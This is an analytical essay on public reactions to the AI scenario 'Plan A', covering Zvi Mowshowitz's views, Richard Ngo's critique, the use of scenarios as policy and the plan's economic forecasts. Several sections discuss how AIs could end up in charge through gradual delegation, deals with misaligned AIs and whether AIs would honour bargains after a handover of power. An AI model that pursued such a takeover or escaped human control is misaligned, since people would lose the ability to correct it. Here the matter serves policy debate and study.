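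The number of outlets makes the discussion look broader than it was, because several relied on the same few writers. Aventine took its quotations about the plan from Alexander's essay and some of its criticism from Mowshowitz. Timewell's first version presented Alexander's estimate of how many chips inspectors could trace as if it were the plan's, and the Czech newsletter opened with a line from Mowshowitz. Hamamoto quotes "sounds great, does not seem like a viable option" from an unnamed American commentator on AI in marketing, and Roetzer used those words on his podcast.

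## What did Zvi Mowshowitz accept and reject?

Aventine and the Czech newsletter both borrowed from Zvi Mowshowitz, an American who writes several long posts a week about AI in his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase. He has a mathematics degree, has worked for the trading firm Jane Street, and is in the Hall of Fame of the card game Magic: The Gathering. He gathered dozens of reactions to Plan A in one place, which made him a convenient source on the debate. He defends the plan against most of its critics but declines to endorse it.

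### The weekly newsletter and the long post

Plan A came out in a busy week for AI news, and Mowshowitz split his weekly round-up in two. *AI #176 Part 1* covered new models, AI-written prose and jobs, and did not mention the plan. In *AI #176 Part 2*, he told readers that he was not covering it yet. The second part's title, "Plan B", is probably a joke and is unrelated to the scenario's own Plan B.

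In Part 2, Mowshowitz gave his opinion of Plan A in one short paragraph. He did not endorse all of its recommendations or predictions, but did endorse "reading Plan A and taking it seriously". He linked to Alexander's introduction and promised full coverage soon.

Below the newsletter, a reader posted a much harsher verdict that could easily be mistaken for Mowshowitz's. The reader thought people would come to depend so heavily on AI advisers that they could no longer change course, and complained that Plan A's own footnotes "blow holes in much of the plan". The comment ends, "If this is the best plan, we're still toast."

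His full coverage, *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, followed later in July. He recommends reading the plan to anyone who reads at least some of his posts or who thought *AI 2027* was worth reading. But he writes "I am not endorsing Plan A", and says he is not suggesting that anyone try to carry it out as written. He thinks the plan still needs a lot of work and that people should do that work. This refusal is firmer than the one in the newsletter, which left open the possibility that he would endorse most of the plan. When one admirer called Plan A the most important thing he had ever read, Mowshowitz commented that he "wouldn't go that far".

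### Why he takes it seriously

Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon. In AI #176, he sorts people by which of three "pills" they have taken. People who have taken the first accept what AI can already do, the second expect it to do more kinds of thinking in future, and the third expect it to do all of them. He has taken the third, and believes that anyone who has not is preparing for the wrong long-term future. He accepts that progress must level off eventually, but sees no reason to expect that near the present level.

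He gave another argument in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, a podcast interview of 4 August 2026. He said each major stage in the history of the universe took about a tenth as long as the one before. If that pattern continued, all the remaining stages together would last about a ninth as long as the latest one (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1000 + ... = 1/9). So anyone who expects twenty more uneventful years has to explain why the pattern should break. This is weak evidence on its own, because the person making the argument chooses which events count as stages, and recent events tend to look more important than distant ones.

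Mowshowitz writes in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that if superintelligence is near, "By default we all probably die", and that the known "light touch" measures do not help much. He expects any solution to require people to give up something they hold sacred, and points out that human survival is one of the things they hold sacred. He mostly asserts, rather than argues, that lighter measures would fail. The main one he discusses is the defensive technology favoured by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Mowshowitz thinks this technology is worthwhile but far from sufficient.

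He went further in August, in response to Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who had written that "with even moderate prudence, things will probably go extraordinarily well". Mowshowitz told The Cognitive Revolution that people need much more than moderate prudence just to have good odds. Even if they did everything basically right, he saw a large chance of disaster unless countries cooperated to a degree he called "reasonably unprecedented". Plan A proposes roughly that kind of cooperation.

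He also thinks that what is politically possible can change quickly. In January 2020, months of lockdown and trillions of dollars in cash payments would have sounded absurd, but governments would have gained a great deal by planning for them. The US government's response to Mythos would have sounded just as unlikely a few months earlier. Mowshowitz therefore thinks a plan that no government would adopt today is still worth working out in detail.

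### The ten objections

Mowshowitz calls disbelief in superintelligence the loudest objection to Plan A, and in some ways the best. He then lists ten others, paraphrasing the critics bluntly. Two are that America would never do it and that China wouldn't either. Others are that the scenario ignores the race between them or makes too much of it, that the plan is too fast or far too slow, and that it is unnecessary because the market will take care of alignment. Critics also object that the plan has real drawbacks and that controls on compute mean dictatorship. Some say it would not work, either for technical reasons or because alignment is too hard, so the world needs a full pause. The remaining objections are that its economic projections are much too optimistic, that it mixes prediction with aspiration, and that it depends on unlikely events.

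Mowshowitz tells those who think America or China would never agree to the plan, "Not with that attitude", and asks them to find an alternative. He flatly rejects the claim that markets will take care of alignment. But he accepts that the plan has real drawbacks and that a slower course would be better if people could achieve it. He says the objection that the plan would not work is strong and worth debating.

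He also agrees with a commenter called Topynate that Plan A is justified only if alignment is hard enough to require the plan but easy enough to solve before the deal collapses. If alignment is easy, the world gives up years of progress for little benefit. If it is extremely hard, the deal may collapse before anyone solves it, and companies will then resume the race with many more chips.

Mowshowitz notices that many of the objections are opposites of each other and takes this as a sign that the authors got something right. That is a poor test, because critics on opposite sides can each be right about a different fault. For example, a plan could be too slow to win political support and still too fast to be safe.

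### Growth, the handover and the deal

Mowshowitz thinks AI 2040: Plan A is too optimistic about the economy, "but not crazy". He thinks the best criticism of its forecasts is that AI spreads slowly through the economy, but agrees with the journalist Shakeel Hashim that this hardly affects its recommendations. He also expects sufficiently advanced AI to overcome most of the obstacles to that spread before long.

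A reader who works on deploying AI disputed that last point in the comments. The reader wrote that legal liability, purchasing rules, unwritten know-how and organisational habits slow adoption, and that greater intelligence does not remove them. New companies built around AI could replace the old ones, but such change has usually taken decades.

Mowshowitz is right that inspectors can count chips, and governments can cap AI capability, whether or not the economy doubles every year. But slower growth would weaken the case for choosing Plan A over a shutdown. Plan A relies on growth to fund what Mowshowitz calls "a dividend of sorts" and to make the deal costly to leave. If AI spreads slowly, governments will have less money to share and will lose less by leaving the deal.

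Mowshowitz agrees with Ngo that the handover of power to AI should be slower than in the scenario. He says the authors would prefer that too, which fits Alexander's remark that the timing serves the story. So the disagreement is more about how to write the ending than about policy.

It is harder to decide what the AIs must be like before anyone hands them power. In *AI 2040 Plan A*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, one of the plan's authors accepted that making AIs competent enough at philosophy may be very difficult, and wished the group had "written (and thought) about this more carefully". The group's most detailed account of the handover assumes Plan C, in which people have much less time. Under Plan A, the author's answer is largely that many people would have years of experience with AIs of about human ability. A slower handover would add to those years, but people would still need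 a way to tell whether an AI's judgement was good.

Mowshowitz also concedes that it would "at best be difficult" to find terms that both governments prefer to having no deal. He thinks such terms probably do not exist if China refuses to accept a permanent American lead, as some commenters expect. He would be "100% fine" with trading away half of the reachable universe, but recognises that others may not be. He hopes that both countries have so much to gain that they will find a way, as governments have with other agreements that looked impossible until they signed them. This is a reason to keep negotiating, but it does not show what concession either government would accept.

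### John Wittle's objection

In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz also says he wanted more about cooperative alignment, the idea that whether AIs cooperate depends partly on how people treat them. He writes that the authors see alignment as a technical and control problem, in which people have to build AIs they can trust. They discuss cooperative alignment only as deals with misaligned AIs. He worries that parts of the plan seem to reward misaligned AIs more than aligned ones. An AI gains nothing by being loyal if people make offers only to the AIs they distrust.

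John Wittle, a commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes, makes a stronger version of the complaint. Wittle found a great deal in the scenario about making AIs trustworthy and nothing about making humans trustworthy to AIs. People treat the AIs as adversaries to the end, and then the AIs take their place in the world without conflict. Wittle thought this very unlikely.

The objection uses terms from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two players cooperate when each gives up some advantage for their mutual benefit, and a player defects by exploiting the other. Wittle argued that people who program cooperation into another mind by force are defecting, and that no moral agent cooperates with someone who defects against it. Wittle wanted people to give AIs real standing, and thought this would require little sacrifice and would not reduce human control.

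Mowshowitz agrees that continuing to treat alignment only as a matter of control would be a serious mistake, but he disagrees with Wittle about the game theory. He argues that the AIs of 2040 are so capable that once people hand over power, people can no longer reward or punish the AIs, so the AIs would have no practical reason to return a favour. He calls the question "far more decision theory than game theory", but does not explain his view of the decision theory.

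Rival decision theories, which are accounts of how a rational agent should choose, differ on whether an AI should keep its side of the bargain after the handover. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action will cause, so a selfish AI would gain nothing by repaying people who can no longer affect it. Under functional decision theory, the agent asks which way of deciding gives the best results, including the results of other people predicting its choices. People have reason to trust an AI if they can predict that it will repay good treatment, so an AI that reasons this way might repay them even after the handover.

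In a discussion of AI identity on The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz said that Anthropic's more advanced Claude models seem to lean towards functional decision theory. If he is right, much of Wittle's practical advice still holds despite Mowshowitz's correction, because treating AIs well before the handover could still influence them once they no longer depend on people.

His point about leverage also applies only after the handover. For most of the 2030s, people still run the data centres and set the AIs' working conditions, so Wittle's game theory is relevant for nearly the whole plan. Mowshowitz doubts that a more cooperative approach would change the plan's central strategies much. He is right about the chip inspections, but the plan also relies on expert-level AIs to do alignment research under guard, and how willingly they do it could matter a great deal.

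### "You either can steer the future or you cannot"

Mowshowitz thinks many objections to Plan A are really objections to anyone steering AI at all. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, he answers them with a general argument:

1. Governments steer the development of AI, or private people and organisations do, or nobody does.
2. If nobody does, people hand over more and more decisions to AIs, because those who refuse lose out to those who do not.
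3. The AIs end up in charge without tricking anyone or firing a shot, and people cannot undo it.
4. Humans, and the things they value, probably do not last long after that.

Mowshowitz accepts that a mostly hands-off approach has worked well in the past, though he says even that took a lot of steering. He adds that people who lack good tools will use bad ones, "as we have recently seen", probably referring to the US government's treatment of new AI models. In AI #176, he discusses a report that the White House was using emergency powers to hold back the most advanced models. In the same report, the departing White House AI adviser said President Trump would never create a formal licensing system. The government was therefore intervening without formal rules, through a process Mowshowitz described as opaque, arbitrary and dependent on the whims of those in power.

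In August he gave more weight to the other side, telling The Cognitive Revolution that concentrated power makes many problems easier because a leader without ruthless competitors can accept inefficiency and keep AI out of parts of life. But a small group then decides for everyone. "None of these decisions are good," he said. "All of them sound terrifying." He thought people who understand the danger of concentrated power often reject it and hope that superintelligence is not real.

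Solving alignment would not remove this dilemma. Mowshowitz said that even a 95 per cent chance of solving it would leave at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. The risk could be higher, in his view, because obedient superintelligences working for rival owners could still push people aside. If that happened in a fifth of the cases where alignment succeeded, for example, the total risk would be 24 per cent (5 per cent plus a fifth of 95 per cent).

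The argument relies most on its second step. Competition does push companies and armies to use whatever works best, but governments already limit it in places. Mowshowitz himself mentions the rules on who may provide healthcare and what people may build. So steering is a matter of degree, which a choice between "can" and "cannot" leaves out.

Even if every step is right, Mowshowitz's argument that somebody has to steer AI supports having some plan, but gives little reason to prefer Plan A. Governments would also steer AI if they shut it down under Plan S, or if America hindered its rivals under Plan B. Davidson, writing for Forethought, accepts the danger that Plan A addresses but thinks the plan's growing stock of chips could make that danger worse. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* offers some "within-frame" objections, meaning reasons to expect the plan to fail at its authors' own goals.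 Mowshowitz's argument does not answer either critique.

The argument also raises a problem for Plan A. In the scenario's 2030s, dozens of companies compete using AIs as good as top human experts, and few people have jobs. Mowshowitz expects people to hand over their decisions under these conditions. The reader who commented below AI #176 similarly argued that the plan creates the conditions for people to lose power to AI and then assumes that democracy survives. The ceiling limits how capable the AIs become, but a company could still put them in charge of everything it does.

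Mowshowitz's argument works better against people who reject planning altogether, such as Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who would rather muddle through. Larsen and his co-authors ask critics to compare Plan A with the best existing plans rather than with "some hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody faces hard choices. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, calls the plan a "floor", a minimum standard for judging politicians' proposals. A plan can meet that standard, and even be the best yet written, without being good enough to carry out, so Mowshowitz is consistent in recommending Plan A while refusing to endorse it.

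In August, Mowshowitz suggested steps much smaller than Plan A. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the easiest first step was an exemption from antitrust law, so that AI companies could test each other's models and make safety agreements. He would then open similar channels to China and begin the physical groundwork for monitoring, which would be as useful for a shutdown as for Plan A. To slow AI down, he would limit training runs and the compute available to unreleased models, because he most fears a cycle in which each model trains the next one faster. He said he would move towards advocating a global pause if AI began to automate AI research on a large scale, or if developers could not counter a biological or cyber threat by releasing a better model first.

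## Is a detailed scenario a useful way to present a policy?

Mowshowitz wants people to plan for superintelligence, but most policy plans are not stories. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, defended the use of scenarios in October 2025, nine months before Plan A came out. Its essay *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that anyone who proposes an AI policy should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and that if they cannot, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

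### The gaps a story can expose

Some proposals turn out to have little content. People who call for "democratic, multinational" development of advanced AI, for example, may not have decided who would do what. Other proposals stop too early. The essay quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who asks those who want America to beat China to human-level AI, "Then what?" China might catch up within a year. America could spend that year sabotaging Chinese projects, buying China off or enjoying the economic growth, and anyone writing a scenario has to pick one.

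Legal liability for AI companies has a different weakness. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company has to choose between using a model it does not trust and losing its lead to a Chinese rival two months behind. A liability law might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it would not help the company with that choice.

The AI Futures Project's best evidence that a detailed scenario is useful comes from drafting its own. The group wanted the United States and China to halt AI development before either had a superhuman programmer, but then realised that much of the technology for checking such a deal did not exist. It added a crash programme to develop that technology, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US effort to produce Covid vaccines. The group reports that this also changed which policies it wanted governments to pursue now.

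A careful timeline could have revealed the same gap without a plot, so the benefit seems to come from putting events in order. But many proposals lack even a timeline. Larsen complained in his follow-up post that nobody had worked through any of the rival plans in nearly as much depth. He wanted scenarios for a shutdown, American regulation before any treaty, limits on each country's stock of chips, and a single international AI project like the physics laboratory CERN.

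The group compares a detailed scenario to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand from every bidder but which isn't enough on its own to win the contract. The group therefore does not treat a good scenario as proof of a good policy.

### How hard a test did Plan A face?

The October essay also recommends asking whether the world in the story is "in equilibrium", meaning that every government and company has already done whatever best serves its interests. The writer needs to explain any exceptions. A commenter objected that this test fails for leaders such as Trump, whose tariffs and export controls did not seem to follow any national interest.

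Plan A applies the test to only one side, because the scenario makes America wise "by narrative fiat", as Alexander puts it in Astral Codex Ten. The blog post *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* calls this the central problem, arguing that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot assume the political change the policy depends on.

The objection is correct, but it only limits the scenario's value as a test. AI 2040: Plan A seriously tries to work out whether a deal could survive Chinese cheating. It says much less about whether an American president would propose such a deal or Congress would pay for it.

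The UK Government Office for Science uses scenarios in nearly the opposite way. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* combines six major uncertainties about AI into five futures and leaves out the government's own policy, so that officials can test a proposal against each future. The AI Futures Project also wrote several scenarios, but Plans B, C, D and S mainly change what America does, so readers learn little from them about how Plan A would fare if, for example, alignment were much harder than the authors expect. In its own essay, the group names relying too much on one scenario as perhaps the biggest risk of the method, and Larsen has asked for versions of Plan A with different assumptions.

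### Alexander's minimum standard

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander makes a more modest case for the scenario. He writes that the justification he remembers best from Kokotajlo is that Plan A should serve as a floor. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres, weaker safety rules to compete with China, or a job retraining programme, voters should ask where they think all this will end. If the answer is worse than Plan A, or there is no answer, voters should consider demanding something better. Alexander also cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready.

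A detailed scenario is a good way to expose a politician who has not thought past the next election. Retraining is the clearest example, because an AI that can do any office job may soon be able to do the jobs people retrain for.

The comparison is less fair to a politician with a small but useful idea. Plan A's happy ending depends on America making one good choice after another, and no politician proposing a real bill can count on that. The AI Futures Project accepts that a modest measure can be worth passing even if it wouldn't change the scenario's ending. So Alexander's standard works best for politicians who claim to have a complete answer to AI.

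Being the best plan available is a low standard at present. Eli Tyre, one of the admirers quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, called Plan A his best guess at what the world should do, but mainly because there were "so few serious contenders".

### Ngo's "Selective Optimism"

The AI Futures Project paid Richard Ngo as a part-time consultant for a year, mostly to criticise drafts. It then asked him to publish his remaining objections alongside the launch, and did not review them first. In *Selective Optimism*, he calls *AI 2040* an "optimistic forecast", which he distinguishes from both a forecast and a set of recommendations. He argues that this form can show how the many details of a good future fit together, but that readers cannot tell which details the authors want, which they are neutral about, and which they dislike but included for realism.

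Ngo's main example is the handover of power to AI in 2040. It could be the best future the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the one they thought would persuade the most people. Ngo wants a far slower handover. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and the handover follows a year later. He writes that even if experts were confident by then, most ordinary people could not understand and consent to the change so quickly. He also objects that a coordinated handover seems to put international regulators in charge, when the citizens of each country should decide how much influence AI has there.

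Ngo suspects the authors might agree with him but answer that nothing slower or more democratic is feasible. Readers cannot tell from the scenario whether this is their view, because an optimistic forecast leaves out both undesirable and implausible events, and a missing event could have been left out for either reason.

Ngo has the same difficulty with the pace of the 2030s, which the scenario calls "five centuries in five years". He doubts that anyone wants this. He thinks that even accelerationists would find it destabilising, and that many of them favour speed because they do not expect things to go that fast. Plan A presents this pace as the hopeful outcome, and so advocates faster progress than almost anyone else does. Ngo worries that this makes slower and better outcomes look politically impossible, and lets opponents claim that even safety advocates want rapid progress.

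This is why he advised the authors to remove every date after the deal. The speed of events should depend on things nobody can predict, such as how alignment research goes and what citizens vote for. He feared that with 2040 in the title, many people would hear only that the authors recommend handing power to AIs by that year.

Neither Axios nor Semafor summarised the plan that way. Ngo's wider complaint about the framing has more support, because Mowshowitz reports that many readers struggled to tell the plan's aims from its predictions.

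The rest of *Selective Optimism* argues that the scenario too readily assumes a race with China and does not explain why AI's effects on the world have lagged behind its test scores.

### Recommended, predicted or only there for the story?

Séb Krier objected that scenarios blur description and recommendation, and that so much detail creates "a false sense of coherence". *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* concedes part of the point about framing, saying the authors wish they had separated description from recommendation more clearly. They answer the second objection by saying that coherence was hard to achieve, because they often had to drop an idea they liked when it contradicted another part of the plan. That is a reason to trust the plan's internal logic, but a consistent scenario can still be unlikely.

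The group wrote a supplement called "Plan A Assumptions" to help readers sort the story's events, and Larsen referred people to it when he answered Ngo. The website gives a shorter rule, which is that adopting Plan A is a recommendation and its effects are predictions.

The rule is too simple, because one event can contain a recommendation, a date that the story needed, and an assumption that could make the plan fail if it is wrong. In the scenario, companies resume training more capable models in January 2030, after the first halt. The authors recommend resuming under the deal's safeguards, but the date is not part of their recommendation. Larsen writes that the countries could stay paused if they were clearly not confident that they could prevent the theft of model weights. He adds, however, that the plan does depend to some extent on the countries eventually agreeing on whether such theft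 is possible.

The scenario includes some proposals that its authors doubt. Krier mocked its heavy tax on AI persuasion, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* admits that "we actually don't love our proposed solution". Someone who read only the scenario would probably take the tax for a firm recommendation.

A commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that the website already covers much of what Ngo wanted. It has an appendix on how plausible and desirable the policies are, and an expandable section on the 2040 handover. But people who read only the story will miss both. Mowshowitz defends the format because he thinks the alternative, telling no stories at all, is far worse. The authors could also have kept the story and labelled its main events in the text.

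### When many unlikely things have to go right

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, first thought Plan A was unrealistic because too many improbable things had to go right. He later decided that the improbability showed how hard the problem is, and that Plan A was the best plan available. Tyler John, who is helping to build the technology for checking a deal, had the same first reaction. He still wants "more nimble plans" as well.

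Both of Hobbhahn's thoughts can be true, since the best available plan may still be likely to fail. How likely it is to fail depends on whether every step is essential. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plan has ten independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success.

| What the plan needs | Chance that it works |
|---|---|
| All ten steps succeed | 11% |
| At least nine succeed | 38% |
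| At least eight succeed | 68% |
| Two particular steps succeed, and the other eight do not matter | 64% |

The first figure is 0.8 to the tenth power, which is correct only if the steps are independent, and real steps rarely are. A public badly frightened by AI could make a treaty, money for inspectors and strict rules for companies all more likely, which would raise the chance that all the steps succeed.

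Greenblatt thinks Plan A resembles the last row. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, he describes it as "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation", and says that verification and very strong transparency would be enough to go "pretty far". But Kokotajlo thinks total research transparency is probably the least likely of the plan's main elements. If one of the two essential steps had a 30 per cent chance, the last figure in the table would fall from 64 to 24 per cent. The plan is much more robust if ordinary auditing could replace full transparency, as some of the authors think.

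The authors mainly doubt that Plan A will happen at all. They put the chance at 3 to 15 per cent, whereas Lifland gives a 72 per cent chance of avoiding an AI takeover once governments attempt it. A commenter on Ngo's post told Kokotajlo that the odds of such a "wishlist scenario" must be too low to be worth thinking about. Even 3 per cent is high enough to justify some planning, given what the authors think is at stake.

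Detail can also lead readers to believe a scenario too much or too little. The October essay warns that people tend to rate an event as more likely once they can picture it easily, so they may believe a vivid story more than they should. Pethokoukis (2026), however, found the plan's economics weak, and this made him wonder about the rest of its imagined world and the policies built on it. In *Superintelligence soon*, he recalled the courtroom principle that a jury may disregard all of a witness's testimony if one part is false. A shorter proposal would have given him fewer reasons for doubt, but also fewer claims to check.

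### Policy as fiction, and its readers

Charlie Bullock, who works on AI law, found it funny that Bay Area rationalists, a community long concerned with AI risk, tend to present important policies as "structurally postmodern medium-form fiction". He joked about opening a bill with a long interactive story about Victorian England. Bullock liked AI 2040: Plan A and was glad that people were thinking about the future in such detail. He insisted only that it was fiction, and did not expect the authors to disagree.

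On 10 July, a reader called huw asked on the Effective Altruism Forum who such scenarios were for. Huw wrote that politicians do not know or care what an acausal trade is (a bargain between parties who cannot communicate but can predict each other). Much of the piece seemed to huw too strange to persuade anyone who spends the day on ordinary politics.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the authors moved the question of how to auction galaxies out of the main text because it might put off policymakers in Washington. In their October essay, they had also warned that busy officials need a clear list of ideas they can scan. Plan A came out without one, and Timewell notes that a one-page policy summary followed only in September.

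A commenter replying to huw suggested that politicians' staff read the scenarios, and that publishing them makes politicians more likely to ask the authors for advice. The commenter doubted that Senator Bernie Sanders would have interviewed Kokotajlo without *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's appearance before a Senate subcommittee in September fits this explanation, although the fame of *AI 2027* may have mattered more than anything in Plan A. The proposals he took to the senators were also short enough to explain without a story.

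## Does the plan make sense if superintelligence is not near?

Plan A's inspections, published research and exposed data centres would have significant drawbacks even if superintelligence never came. Many critics did not expect superintelligence soon, so they thought the world would get nothing in return.

Defenders of the plan agree that it makes sense only if superintelligence is near. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz writes that people who doubt this "should absolutely not want to implement Plan A", and that adopting it would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. Alexander concedes that if AI will bring only a few "gee-whiz" innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything.

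A government would need less confidence that superintelligence is near if the plan removed more danger or wasted less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Plan A would lower the chance of losing everything by 20 percentage points if superintelligence is near, and would waste 3 per cent of everything people value if it is not. The plan is then worth adopting if the chance that superintelligence is near is above 13 per cent. If the plan lowered the danger by only 5 points and wasted 10 per cent, the threshold would be 67 per cent. Mowshowitz mentions the argument that the plan's downsides are small enough to justify it without much confidence that superintelligence is near, but he does not find this obvious.

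Some of the plan's drawbacks would shrink if AI advanced slowly, because a cap on capability does not restrain a company that cannot reach it. The scenario's president acts only after several shocks, and without them the deal would probably never happen. One of Mowshowitz's readers said a pause could be worthwhile even without superintelligence, for example to stop companies from releasing models that enable mass cyberattacks.

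### Lee's doubt and Kokotajlo's trends

The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he did not know where to start. He described "an epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people, like him, who do not. He wrote that each side can hardly believe the other is serious. Joshua Saxe was blunter, asking why people had not learned from the case of radiologists, whom AI was expected to replace but did not.

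Lee questions how powerful superintelligence would be more than when it will arrive. Someone who shares this doubt could accept that AI will outperform every expert by 2030 and still think that running an economy or winning a war depends on much besides intelligence. Mowshowitz admits that he has found no argument that persuades such people.

The case for early superintelligence that Kokotajlo gave to 80,000 Hours rests largely on two trends. The length of the programming tasks that AI can complete alone has grown exponentially for years. He thinks this growth is now speeding up, although the best-known test, by the research organisation METR, has become too easy to show whether he is right.

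His other trend is revenue. He values automating the whole economy at about $40 trillion a year, and expects AI capable of it to arrive while AI companies still earn much less than that. He does not expect Anthropic's recent growth to continue, since it would take the company's revenue to $10 trillion in two years. But he thinks even OpenAI's slower growth, which roughly triples revenue each year, would reach the relevant level by the early 2030s. This is the weaker of the two arguments, because fast-growing companies nearly always slow down as they get large.

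Lee could accept both trends and still keep his objection. Kokotajlo partly answers it when he explains why the scenario seems fantastic to people. He thinks most of these people imagine AI progress as wider use of today's models. He expects even that to change the world over the next twenty years about as much as the internet did, and he thinks an AI as good as a top expert in every profession would change it far more.

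### Ngo's gap between test scores and effects

Ngo thinks that if people ten or twenty years ago had been told how today's AI scores on tests, they would have predicted a transformed world in which AI held great political power, had made far-reaching scientific breakthroughs, or had at least wiped out many office jobs. In July 2026 he wrote that none of this had happened. He argues that anyone who predicts a sudden leap in AI's power should therefore explain why the next decade will not disappoint in the same way.

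He offers three possible causes. AI systems may rely on memory more than people do, so good results on familiar tasks may exaggerate how well they handle unfamiliar ones. Some steps in putting AI to use may be "weak links" that hold back everything else. He favours the third explanation, that clever individuals do not automatically produce progress. He notes that psychology has had many brilliant researchers but has made little robust progress in understanding the mind, and has had to discard many findings that nobody could repeat.

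Ngo still expects rapid change by historical standards. His median forecast is that in ten to twenty years, control over AI will matter about as much in world politics as control over the American or Chinese military does today.

Kokotajlo answered that the public predictions he had made about AI's effects since 2021 had been fairly accurate. He had overestimated AI's use in persuasion, but AI companies' revenue and AI's contribution to economic growth had both exceeded his forecasts. He also argued that speeding up AI research inside the companies is a real-world effect, and probably the most important one. The second point is stronger, because Ngo had already made an exception for the companies' revenue.

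Another commenter thought the gap came from the choice of tests. They thought that someone told in advance that AI would manage three-hour programming tasks 80 per cent of the time by mid-2026 would have predicted roughly the $100 billion that companies now earn from AI coding. On this view, exam-style tests misled people because somewhat narrow systems that pass them proved surprisingly easy to build. The reply was that these systems are not narrow in the older sense, and that the next ten years could bring the same surprise.

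The reader who works on deploying AI mostly accepts other people's timelines. This reader blamed AI's slow spread on a "muck layer" of legal liability, purchasing rules and unwritten know-how that takes a lot of human effort to get through, and pointed out that companies have hired more people to install models as the models have improved. The reader also cited the Remote Labor Index, a test made from freelance projects, on which AI had recently reached 16 per cent. Those projects were already freer of such obstacles than most work.

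Alexander considers the same problem in *My AI Opinions*. Adopting computers was hard partly because a company needed an IT department and security experts. A capable enough AI could do that work, connect itself to the company's systems and train the staff. But he calls regulation a very strong argument for a longer delay. An AI that is good at installing software still cannot take the legal blame when something goes wrong, so he and the reader agree on one of the main obstacles.

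### Growth, jobs and the citizen's dividend

The scenario's growth comes from treating AIs as an extra population of workers. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the human workforce grows by a couple of per cent a year, while the AI workforce would grow as fast as factories could make chips and robots, perhaps doubling once or twice a year. At first the AIs are few and can do only desk jobs. Once they outnumber people and have robots to do physical work, the whole economy grows roughly as fast as the AI workforce.

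Growth could speed up abruptly. Suppose AI workers start at 1 per cent of the human workforce, double in number every six months, and each produce as much as a person. Total output rises by about 3 per cent in the first year, 12 per cent in the second, 41 per cent in the third and 117 per cent in the fourth. Ordinary growth in the early years would therefore be weak evidence against explosive growth later. But the example assumes that an AI can replace a person in every job.

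In the scenario, governments slow this growth by limiting the number of chips and robots and making companies buy permits for them. Revenue from the permits funds the citizen's dividend. *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, an article on the financial news site Benzinga, describes the payments in the most detail. *Brief #14*, from Windfall Trust's newsletter on the economics of AI, gives a growth rate for 2032.

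| Projection | Year | Population | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 2032 | Not stated | 50% | Windfall Trust |
| Economic growth | 2032–33 | Not stated | About 85% | 80,000 Hours |
| Total output and average real wealth | The 2030s as a whole | World | About 200 times larger | AI Futures Project |
| People with jobs | 2036–37 | Americans | 8% | 80,000 Hours |
| Citizen's dividend | 2032 | Each American adult | $45,000 | Benzinga |
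| Citizen's dividend | 2035 | Each American adult | $1 million | Benzinga |
| Citizen's dividend | 2040 | Each American adult | $10 million | Benzinga |
| Payments abroad | At first | Adults outside America and China, on average | $1,200 a year | Benzinga |
| Payments abroad | 2035 | Adults outside America and China, on average | $10,000 a year | Benzinga |

The growth figures are compatible if growth speeds up during 2032 and 2033. An economy that grows 200-fold in ten years grows by an average of 70 per cent a year, which lies between those figures.

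The 8 per cent employment figure is harder to reconcile with the 17 per cent Hamamoto found for 2038, because employment would have to double within a year or two for both to be right.

The dividends are also highly unequal. An American adult receives a hundred times as much in 2035 as the average adult abroad, and China gets no payments because it has its own AI boom. The investor James Chanos, known for betting against overvalued companies, joked that the million-dollar dividend would arrive around the time SpaceX was worth more than the world's output.

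Windfall Trust attributed the 50 per cent figure to "aggressive modeling choices" that remove most of the frictions in a real economy. The scenario's economic model assumes that AI will soon replace human researchers and that work people want done by a human adds almost nothing to output. Séb Krier doubted that data-centre permits alone could pay for such a large expansion of the welfare state.

The weak links Ngo mentions show why the assumption about human work matters so much. Suppose AI does nine tenths of the work of building a hospital instantly, while people do the remaining tenth at their usual speed. Hospitals then go up ten times as fast, and further improvements in AI make no difference until AI can do the last tenth. A tenfold gain would be enormous, but the scenario needs a 200-fold gain.

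The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They suggest a baseline of 4 to 5 per cent, which would make the economy about one and a half times as large after ten years. They point out that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario. Yet they call themselves "extremely bullish" on AI and think its abilities are already exploding. They expect a delay because of how an economy turns new abilities into output.

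Andy Masley, who reviewed the scenario before its release, has no firm view on whether AI will advance as fast or replace as many workers as it assumes. He said that once he accepted those assumptions, it was surprisingly hard to find flaws in the conclusions. The dispute over the economics is therefore mostly about the assumptions, and would be hard to settle by checking the arithmetic.

### Would slower growth change the advice?

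Hashim and Mowshowitz think the plan's advice can be good even if its economic forecast is wrong. The best reason to agree with them is that an intelligence explosion could begin inside a few AI companies. Those companies already have the data centres and engineers, and they can use AI for their own research without first persuading a hospital or a court to trust it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the world would be much safer if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last, but that they are doing the opposite.

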